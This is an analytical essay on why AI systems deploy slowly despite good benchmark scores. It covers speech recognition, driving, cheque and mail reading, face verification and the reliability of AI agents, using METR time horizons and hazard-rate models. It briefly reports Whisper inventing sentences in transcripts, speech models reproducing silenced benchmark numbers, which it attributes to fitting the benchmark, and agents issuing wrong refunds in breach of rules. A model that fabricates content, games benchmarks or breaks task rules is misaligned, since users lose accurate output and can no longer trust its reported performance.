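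The Open ASR Leaderboard still ranks models by word error rate in 2026, and no measure of meaning has replaced it. Some developers also run their own tests. According to the gmagazine roundup, Cohere asked trained reviewers to compare transcripts for meaning, names and invented text, and they preferred those from its own Transcribe model to those from OpenAI's Whisper 64% of the time.

### Invented sentences and medical notes

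Older speech systems usually turned unclear audio into gibberish. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, generates its transcript one piece at a time, much as a chatbot generates a reply, so it can produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran it on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained an invented phrase or sentence, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or a false claim about someone. Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long pauses, which are common in the speech of people with aphasia.

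The word error rate barely reflects this problem. An invented ten-word passage in a 1,000-word transcript adds one percentage point to the rate, the same as ten misheard instances of "the".

OpenAI reduced the problem in later versions, and the researchers found nothing comparable in several competing services. But the problem persists in newer models. Cohere warns that Transcribe is prone to producing text for silent passages and recommends filtering them out first. Lebryk and colleagues silenced numbers in audiobook recordings, and some of the top models wrote the exact missing number in 30% to 40% of cases. The models did this less often on newly made recordings, so much of this behavior comes from fitting the benchmark.

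Doctors' offices have adopted speech recognition quickly despite these risks. "Ambient scribes" record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the medical note. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based scribe from the company Nabla. Nabla deleted the original audio for privacy, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the note couldn't check it against the recording.

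Doctors are supposed to read and correct each draft, and the evidence so far suggests that they need to. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, doctors reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors. Nabla's scribe reduced the time they spent on notes by about 10%, while Microsoft's made no significant difference. A Californian medical group estimated that scribes had saved its doctors nearly 16,000 hours over about 2.5 million visits, or about 22 seconds a visit. Checking the drafts probably takes up part of the time that doctors save on typing.

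### Dictation, captions and drive-throughs

At 150 words a minute, an error rate of 5% produces 450 wrong words an hour. Speech products spread anyway because users can correct the errors, whereas a passenger in a driverless car can't undo a collision. Someone dictating a message sees the words appear and can fix them before sending it, and someone whose voice search goes wrong can repeat it or type it.

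Captions fit this explanation less well. Most viewers can hear the speech and notice a bad caption, but deaf viewers, who depend on captions most, often can't tell when one is wrong. Automatic captions spread partly because most online videos would otherwise have had none.

Drive-through restaurants show that speech recognition can be hard to use successfully even when its errors are easy to notice and do little harm. A customer can hear the order read back or see it on a screen, and the worst outcome is usually the wrong food. But the microphone is outdoors, engines are running, passengers talk over one another, and each correction holds up a line of cars. McDonald's ended a trial of IBM's ordering system at more than 100 restaurants in July 2024. Presto, which sold a similar system, disclosed in 2023 that remote workers were helping with more than 70% of orders. Taco Bell had installed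 voice ordering at over 500 drive-throughs by August 2025, when its technology chief said the company was reconsidering where to use it. Restaurants also lose much of the saving in labour if an employee has to stand by to take over orders.

### Hannun's forecasts

Hannun's 2017 article ended with a list of open problems for the next five years, including accents, noise, telling speakers apart, using context, measuring misunderstandings and responding faster. Developers have made progress on all of them except measuring misunderstandings. Hannun was too pessimistic about data. He thought no one could collect enough transcribed speech to cover every accent, and estimated that American English alone would need more than 5,000 hours. OpenAI avoided this problem by training Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio that already had transcripts, though their quality varied.

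Four years later, Hannun (2021) made forecasts for 2030 in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*.

| Forecast for 2030 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines do 99% of transcription, and people check it and handle the hard parts | Plausible: by 2022 machines cost 3 to 7 cents a minute and people 79 cents or more |
| Researchers stop publishing papers that only lower the error rate on a common benchmark | Not yet, though the best scores are now very close together |
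| Most speech recognition runs on the user's own device | Mixed: many phones do it, but Amazon withdrew the option from its Echo speakers in March 2025 |
| Models that first learn from unlabelled audio become pervasive | Doubtful: they make up 19% of the approaches on the Open ASR Leaderboard, and the best ranks 53rd |
| Voice assistants improve only incrementally | Wrong: since 2024, assistants built on large language models have held open-ended spoken conversations |
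| People don't wear augmented-reality glasses that they control by voice | Arguably wrong: Meta began selling glasses with a display and a voice assistant in September 2025 |

Hannun correctly saw that understanding language, and no longer recognising words, was the main obstacle for voice assistants. He didn't expect anyone to solve it by 2030. Large language models solved much of it within three years, and the advance came from training on text, not from better speech recognition. Word error rates alone would not have shown this advance, just as in 2016 they did not show how badly the same systems handled a noisy room or an unfamiliar accent.

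## Which features of a task predict a long tail

Dictation spread while the software still got about one word in twenty wrong, yet drive-through restaurants struggled to use similar technology to take orders. An error rate alone doesn't predict when people can rely on a system, because tasks differ in how much trouble the remaining errors cause. When people blame a "long tail" for a delay, they may mean that a task contains very many rare situations, that failures in those situations do great harm, or that nobody can tell how often the failures happen. Driving has all three difficulties, which makes them easy to confuse, but many tasks have only one or two.

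### Eight features and how to measure them

| Difficulty | Feature of the task | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Many rare situations | Open environment: nobody can list or limit what the system will meet | Missing mass, estimated from the share of logged cases that are the only one of their kind |
| Many rare situations | Other people react to what the system does | Failure rate in live use divided by failure rate on recordings |
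| Many rare situations | Conditions differ by site and change over time | Error at a new site divided by error at the old one, and the yearly rise in error if nobody updates the system |
| Costly failures | Harm is severe or irreversible | Cost of a typical failure divided by the value of handling one case |
| Costly failures | People already do the job very reliably | Human failures per hour or per case in ordinary work |
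| Costly failures | No chance to pause, check, retry or hand over | Time between the first sign of trouble and the harm, compared with the time a person needs to step in |
| Slow proof | Feedback is rare or delayed | Years of use needed to confirm the target failure rate, plus the wait for each outcome |
| Slow proof | Errors are hard to see | Share of known errors that users fail to notice |

Rare situations slow improvement, which delays products that need a low failure rate. They matter much less when a moderate failure rate is acceptable.

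A product needs to be more reliable when its failures do more harm. Judging by how often test drivers took over, the failure rate of Google's cars fell tenfold about every 43 months between 2015 and 2020. At that pace, a task that requires a failure rate a thousand times lower than another would take nearly 11 years longer. Deployment also takes longer when people already do the task reliably, because customers and regulators compare a machine with the people it would replace.

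When a system's reliability takes a long time to prove, a regulator or insurer that demands evidence first will delay its deployment. If nobody demands evidence, errors that are hard to see can help the product spread before it works well. Mammogram software from the 1990s, for example, reached most American clinics even though it didn't help doctors find more cancers.

Karpathy told Patel that the gap between a demonstration and a product is especially large where failure does too much harm, and that many jobs don't have this property. Harm can't fully explain the gap, though, because the gap has also been large at drive-throughs, where a mistake usually means the wrong food.

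### Scores for five tasks

Few of these measurements exist for any task, so the scores below are judgements.

| Task | Many rare situations | Costly failures | Slow proof | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | High: open roads, people who react, roadworks that change | High: crashes are irreversible, people rarely have serious ones, and a car may have only seconds to act | High: crashes are obvious, but deaths are too rare to count quickly | Public driverless taxis since 2020, in limited areas |
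| Chest X-ray reading | Medium: many possible findings, and hospitals differ, but patients don't react to the software | Medium: a missed cancer can kill, but radiologists can take the hard cases | High: readers disagree, and the true diagnosis may come late or never | European certification in 2022 for software that reports some normal X-rays alone |
| Mammography screening | Low: one main question and standard views | Medium: a missed cancer can kill, but a second reader or a later screening may catch it | High: few women screened have cancer, and missed cancers take months or years to appear | Failure of the 1990s software to find more cancers, then good trial results for newer software used with radiologists |
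| Dictation | Medium: any name or accent, but one willing speaker near the microphone | Low: the user can correct the text | Low: wrong words appear on the screen | Wide use since the early 2010s |
| Unattended voice ordering | High: engine noise, overlapping voices, customers who change their minds | Medium: errors do little harm, but an employee has to stand by | Low: customers notice wrong orders | Mixed results, with one large trial abandoned in 2024 |

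The extremes fit. Dictation has the lowest scores and spread first, while driving has the highest scores and took much longer than companies promised.

The features are poor at predicting which of the tasks in between became reliable first. Driverless taxis opened to the public before European regulators certified software to report chest X-rays without a radiologist, and restaurants were still having trouble with voice ordering in 2025. Differences in spending probably explain part of this. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and probably no one has spent nearly as much on drive-throughs. The features may therefore predict how much work a task needs better than they predict when it will become reliable, which also depends on how much investors will pay for that work.

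### Reading cheques

Banks began using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s, long before ImageNet. The tests for this technology had many of the faults that later affected image benchmarks. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) describes how their group at AT&T first tested digit recognition on 1,200 digits written by 12 cooperative friends. Programs soon got more than 99% right, so the group dropped the test as too easy. It then used digits cut from US ZIP codes on real envelopes, but the automatic cutting had mangled about 2% of the test digits.

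In a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), programs with error rates below 1% on held-out training data did much worse on the test because of a distribution shift. Paid census workers had written the training digits, while uncooperative high-school students had written the test digits. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups to make the MNIST benchmark, on which their best system misread 0.7% of digits. Even at that rate, a system would misread about 3.5% of five-digit ZIP codes if the errors were independent.

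Banks could use imperfect cheque-reading machines because they didn't need them to read every cheque. One bank considered a machine worth buying if it could read half the cheques with less than 1% error and leave the rest to staff. AT&T's system was one of the first to meet this standard on a realistic mix of business and personal cheques. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and left 17% unread. The previous system also misread 1% but left 31% unread. One per cent of 646 is six or seven cheques, so the true error rate could have been between about 0.3% and 2%.

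Banks started using the system in June 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day.

The developers had narrowed the task by having their system read the amount in numerals and ignore the amount in words. The system tried many ways of dividing the ink into characters, scored the possible readings and discarded any that didn't form a valid amount. It estimated its confidence by comparing the best reading with all the alternatives. It could accept "25.00" if that scored far above every other reading, but a person had to review the amount if "26.00" was almost as likely.

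### Error rates when a system can decline

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective error if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

Suppose a machine reads 1,000 cheques and ranks them by confidence. It misreads one of the 500 it is most confident about, six of the next 300, 30 of the next 150 and 25 of the last 50.

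| Cheques answered | Cheques left to staff | Wrong answers | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 62 | 6.2% |
| 950 | 50 | 37 | 3.9% |
| 800 | 200 | 7 | 0.9% |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |

Declining a fifth of the cheques cuts the error rate sevenfold, and declining half cuts it 31-fold, which adds one and a half nines of reliability without any improvement in the software.

The best threshold depends on costs. If a wrong answer costs *E* and passing the case to a person costs *H*, the system should answer when *pE* < *H*, or *p* < *H*/*E*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong. Suppose it costs 50 cents to recover a letter sent to the wrong place and 5 cents to have a person sort it. The machine should answer whenever it is more than 90% sure. If a crash costs $1 million and a call to a remote assistant costs $1, a car should continue alone only if the probability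 of a crash is below one in a million.

This rule shows how the difficulties combine. Severe harm raises *E*, and having nobody available to take over raises *H*. When there are many rare situations, fewer cases have an error probability *p* below *H*/*E*. When proving reliability takes a long time, developers can't be sure what *p* is.

Letting a system decline uncertain cases can't remove the errors it makes with full confidence. If 0.4% of answers are wrong at every level of confidence, no confidence threshold can bring the error rate among the cases it answers below 0.4%. ChestLink, for example, left most chest X-rays to radiologists but still cleared some abnormal ones.

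Selective prediction also works best when each case can be handled separately. A bank can pass one cheque to a clerk without holding up the others, but a self-driving car can't skip a difficult stretch partway through a journey. A robotaxi company can still rule out whole districts or kinds of weather before a trip starts, which is the purpose of an operational design domain.

### Reading addresses

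Machines have sorted letters with printed addresses since the mid-1960s, according to IAPR, an association of pattern-recognition researchers. Handwritten addresses took another 30 years. The US Postal Service made the job easier by starting with the ZIP code. The computerised readers it introduced in 1982 read only that part of the address at first, and their successors read whole addresses in the 1990s, according to Mailing Systems Technology's *The Postal Service Revolution*.

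Before the US Postal Service upgraded its software, its remote computer readers could handle about 2% of handwritten addresses. The first system designed for handwriting went into use in Tampa, Florida, in 1996. The Postal Service installed the new software nationally in 1997, and the share soon reached 23%, according to Mailing Systems Technology. Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999) puts it at about 53% by July 1999, and Tech Monitor gives a later figure of 86%.

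The mail-reading machines were useful long before they could read most handwriting. WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually* puts the cost of sorting 1,000 letters at about $5 by machine and more than $55 by hand, so each letter a machine read correctly saved about five cents. If a letter the machine rejected cost no more to sort than before, the average cost per 1,000 handwritten letters falls from about $54 when machines read 2% of them to $29 at 53% and $12 at 86%.

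These read rates don't show how many letters went to the wrong place. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* says that establishing the correct answers is extremely expensive. It proposes collecting a million images of handwritten addresses from at least 120 of the Postal Service's 251 sites, then checking only a sample. Proving that a system is reliable can therefore be slow even for an easy product. The Postal Service could tolerate some uncertainty about its error rate because a misrouted letter does little harm.

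### Verifying faces

Face verification software decides whether two photos, such as a passport picture and one taken at a gate, show the same person. It gives each pair a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the software accepts photos of two different people, but more misses, in which it rejects two photos of the same person.

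NIST regularly tests face verification programs. In August 2020, the most accurate ones failed to match 0.25% to 0.35% of photo pairs showing the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. The visa photo results used a threshold that allowed one false match per million comparisons. By March 2026, NIST had tested more than 350 programs, and the one ranked 112th on border photos missed only 1.08% of matches at the same false-match rate, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

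A passport gate that fails to recognise a traveller does little harm, because the traveller can try again or show a document to an officer. If the gate missed 0.3% of travellers per attempt and two attempts were independent, both would fail for about one traveller in 100,000. In practice both fail more often than that, because an old passport photo can spoil both attempts.

False-match rates are also unusually easy to measure, because a collection of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of different people. Photos of about 2,450 people therefore provide 3 million comparisons. If none of them produced a false match, and if the comparisons were independent, the rule of three would put the rate below one in a million. Pairs that share a person aren't independent, so a real test needs more photos, but still far fewer people than comparisons.

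Face recognition improved at roughly the pace of Google's self-driving cars. In 2018, NIST found that it had become 20 times as accurate in about five years, as developers adopted convolutional networks, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition 20 times more accurate with advances in convolutional neural networks*. That is roughly one nine every 46 months. The measures differ too much for a precise comparison, but they suggest that face recognition became dependable sooner mainly because its users needed fewer nines.

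Airlines can make the task easier still because they know who has booked a seat. The United States began testing boarding by face in late 2018. A camera photographs each passenger, and the software searches for a match among the people expected on the flight. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) simulated this for 567 flights with 420 passengers each, using real photos from US border crossings. They set the threshold so that one in 3,333 searches for people not on the list would produce a match.

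| People on the list | Earlier photos of each person | Share missed by the most accurate program |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | One | 0.13% |
| 420 | Six on average | 0.02% |
| 42,000 | One | 0.43% |

With a single earlier photo per passenger, the best program boarded 428 of the 567 flights without missing a passenger. If the misses had been spread at random, only about 330 flights would have had none, so the misses were clustered on some flights. Grother and colleagues caution that their photos may not represent those taken at real gates. US law required verification of only 97% of travellers' departures, and airline staff could check anyone the software missed.

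The same technology caused serious trouble when the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it on people entering its stores. US regulators found that it produced thousands of false matches, and in December 2023 they banned the company from using face recognition for five years. False matches rarely have a chance to occur at a boarding gate, because nearly everyone there is supposed to match someone on the list, whereas most people who enter a shop are not on its list. With one false alarm per 3,333 searches, a chain with a million visits a week would get 300 false alarms a week, and each could lead staff to confront an innocent customer.

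A low average can also hide a high error rate for some groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes an algorithm that produced about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which made false matches more likely but accounts for only a small part of the difference. A system normally applies one threshold to everybody, and it may be strict enough for one group but far too loose for another. Singal reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) that such disparities persisted in September 2026.

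Software can also decline a case because the image quality is poor, as Google's retinopathy system did in Thailand. This rule is becoming less useful for faces. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports that low quality scores don't always predict matching failures. Software that rejects every low-scoring picture would therefore turn away some people it could have recognised.

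### Weaknesses of the list

Anyone who draws up a list of features after seeing the outcomes can make it fit. This list has eight features and only about as many cases, so many other lists would fit equally well. Knowing the outcome can also influence the scores. Voice ordering gets a medium score for costly failures because an employee has to stand by, but someone scoring it in 2015 might have considered only the risk of serving the wrong food and scored it low.

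These features also tend to occur together. People take the most care when mistakes can kill, so tasks with severe harms usually have a reliable human baseline. That care also makes serious failures rare, which makes feedback scarce. Driving has all of these features and dictation has none, so comparing the two can't show which feature matters most.

If researchers study only products that arrived late, any feature those products share can look like a cause of delay. Noisy labels and distribution shift affected every field in which forecasts went wrong, but they also affected digit recognition, which banks were using within a few years. So a flawed benchmark isn't enough to cause a long delay. Including cheque reading, address reading and face recognition helps correct the selection bias, but these cases were chosen because they succeeded.

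Christiano raised a similar objection after losing his bets on robotaxis. He thought that people who expected reliability to hold back AI everywhere were relying too much on the example of driving. He pointed out that driving is unusual even for humans, because most minutes are easy and the main challenge is to avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones.

Comparisons within one technology are better evidence than comparisons between fields. Face recognition did well in simulated boarding but badly in Rite Aid's shops, and speech recognition did well in dictation but badly at drive-throughs. The software in each pair was similar, so the task probably explains much of the difference. But the tasks in each pair differ in several features at once, and the companies may have differed in competence.

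A fair test would start with tasks on which software has recently matched people on a benchmark. People who don't know how the products are doing would score each task on these features, and researchers would check five years later which tasks had reached unattended use. If the low-scoring tasks did no better than high-scoring ones with similar investment, the list of features would be wrong.

We can also draw narrower predictions from the list. Where the law allows both, software that clears normal mammograms without a radiologist should enter routine use before software that reports every chest X-ray without one. The opposite order would be evidence against the list. So would a product that handled a task with three high scores and went from human parity to unattended use in two or three years, without remote staff or limits on where it worked.

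The claim that rare situations delayed self-driving cars needs a separate check, because the seriousness of driving failures could explain the delay on its own. If a robotaxi company's failure log consisted mostly of repeats, the variety of rare situations would not be the main obstacle. Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes is weak evidence of this, although the layouts may have differed each time.

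## How reliable AI agents are now

AI agents are systems built on a language model that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They write and test code, change customers' bookings, or click through web pages for a user. Developers mostly compare agents by their average success rate on a benchmark, but that rate leaves out much of what a user needs to know, as it did for self-driving cars and systems that read X-rays.

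### One success and repeated success

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always fails the same tasks. Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks on average. If each run has an independent 10% chance of failing, the agent completes a given task eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, the share of tasks it completes eight times in a row is still 90%.

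| Share of tasks completed | If failures are random | If the same tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| On average | 90% | 90% |
| At least once in eight runs (pass@8) | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| In all eight runs (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |

The two patterns of failure need different remedies. If failures are random and the user can check the result, a second attempt can cut a 10% failure rate to 1%, which adds a nine of reliability. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can work this way. If the same tasks always fail, retrying them is useless, but a company can identify them and give them to people. A second attempt also doesn't help when a mistake takes effect at once, as when an agent refunds the wrong amount.

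Real agents fall between these extremes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was therefore about 50%. If each run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have passed eight runs in a row on only 0.4% of the tasks, but it might actually do so on about a third.

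METR typically runs each task only six to eight times, so an agent might be reliable on fewer tasks than it appears to be. An agent that passes all six runs of a task could still have a failure rate as high as 39% on that task, at 95% confidence.

### Two years of models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistent agents are from run to run. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, with agents that talk to customers, change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

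Each agent tried each task five times under identical conditions, with the model's deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed names and data formats in the agents' tools, and made tools fail with 20% probability. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics cover | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Weak in all models, with little improvement |
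| Robustness | Whether agents still succeed after tool faults, format changes and rewording | Most models cope with faults and format changes, but many still stumble over rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | Confidence matches success rates much better in recent models, but doesn't always separate successes from failures |
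| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how harmful the violations are | Far fewer violations in recent models, and few severe ones |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It improved moderately on τ-bench over the two years and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents usually chose similar kinds of action in each run but took them in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to solve a task. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

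Agents may fail less often than they did in 2024 even though this score has risen only slightly, because the researchers designed the metrics to be independent of average success. If an agent completes a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 for an agent that always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent whose success rate rose from 10% to 50% on every task would be far more useful, yet its consistency would fall from 0.64 to 0.

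However, consistency can't stay low once failures become rare. An agent with an average success rate of 95% must score at least 0.81 on consistency, no matter how its failures are spread across tasks. Low consistency is therefore a sign that these agents still failed fairly often.

The study has other limits. Its two benchmarks cover little of what people use agents for. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold might give different results. They also used a language model to judge which rules the agents had broken. The most recent models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

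The benchmarks are also too small to demonstrate high reliability. If an agent completed 26 tasks five times each without failing, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 2.3%, based on 130 runs. The true upper limit is higher because repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. At a 2.3% failure rate, a company whose agent handles 1,000 conversations a day could have about 20 failures daily.

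### Time horizons

Another way to track agents is by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time skilled people typically need for tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

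METR now estimates horizons from about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second and the longest more than 20 hours. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, each agent gets its own curve, in which the probability of completing a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate. The 80% horizon is *h*/4^(1/β).

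Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. The 12-hour figure is rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that METR's task suite has few very long tasks, many of which have guessed completion times. Excluding the tasks METR has published lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR added a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

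The estimates also depend on the type of curve METR fits. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

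Human completion times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons are therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether to trust one with a particular eight-hour job.

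In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the relevant abilities in the update's title as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker where success depends on judgement. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and when they designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them clearly useful.

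### The constant-hazard model

Few customers would accept an agent that fails half the time, so the time horizon at 99% reliability matters more for unattended work. METR doesn't publish one because the estimate would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could make it inaccurate. By the rule of three, showing 99% reliability at a single task length takes about 300 independent tasks without a failure, which is more than METR has across all lengths.

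Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to calculate the missing figure. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would take to do it. This would be true if a task were a chain of small steps and failing any step ruined the whole task. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, the hazard is the chance of failing at a given moment after getting that far.

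If the hazard is a constant λ per minute, the probability of getting through a task of *t* minutes is e⁻ᵡ, where χ = λ*t*. At the 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, this probability is 0.5, so λ*T*₅₀ = −ln 0.5. At the horizon for another success rate *p*, λ*T*ₚ = −ln *p*. Dividing one equation by the other removes λ:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln *p*/ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is then about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the horizon roughly tenfold. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

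### How well the model fits

The 80% horizon gives a simple check, because METR estimates it separately from the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes both values for GPT-5 from METR's report.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
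| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes | A little over 1 hour |

Ord's prediction is too high for all three models. Ord had data for only the first of them, and for that model the prediction was within the margin of error. The growing gap could mean that newer agents improved more on long tasks than on consistent success, but METR's choice of curve may explain much of it. In METR's altered data for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was almost a quarter of the 50% horizon, close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

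Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption more formally by letting the hazard change with task length. He used the Weibull distribution, in which the probability of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *s* is a time scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and declines if *k* is below 1. He found that *k* was below 1 for every model he tested, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people *k* was about 0.37, so their success rates fall more slowly on very long tasks.

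These results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate.

METR's data compare tasks of different lengths and don't track when in a task an agent fails, so a declining hazard isn't evidence that agents become steadier as they work. Ord pointed out in his original paper that mixing easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if each task had a constant hazard. GPT-5's results look like they come from such a mixture, since it always passed some two-hour tasks and never passed others.

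The table compares GPT-5's horizons under three curves, which all give the same horizon at 50%. The logistic column uses METR's estimates at 50% and 80%, and the Weibull column uses a *k* of 0.6, which Ord considers typical.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's logistic curve | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 21 minutes |
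| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |

At 99%, the constant-hazard figure is 17 times the Weibull figure. The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. According to Ord, the Weibull curve in Hamilton's fits gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, a wider gap than the table shows for GPT-5. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

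Success may not follow any smooth curve as tasks get longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. An agent would therefore succeed only slightly more often on two-minute tasks than on 30-minute ones, so a small gain in ability could move its 80% or 99% time horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

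The one-seventieth estimate is probably optimistic, because the hazard seems to decline, which would make the tasks that an agent completes 99% of the time shorter than Ord's first model implies. Even that estimate gives only ten minutes for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

### Paid projects and daily work

Agents have nevertheless become much more useful in a short time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had scored about 21%.

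Successes rose sixteenfold in 13 months, while the failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, or about a fifth of a nine. A client who can check the work and reject it gains a great deal from an agent that succeeds on two projects in five. But the failure rate is still far too high for someone who wants to send the work on without reading it.

A score of 100% would also be too strict a standard for human parity on this index. If two equally skilled professionals did the same projects, each would match or beat the other at least half the time on average. Parity is therefore somewhere above 50%, depending on how often evaluators see no difference, and Fable 5.2 may be closer to it than its score of 41.3% suggests.

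AI agents have done less well in tests on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from the group's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two models that lead its index of general capabilities.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of agents. He estimated that, at 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for comparable models. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

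The size of this gap is doubtful. METR had not measured the models in question, so Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from a general capability index. Some real requests may also be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an objection he discusses. If more than a fifth of requests of every length were like that, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any length.

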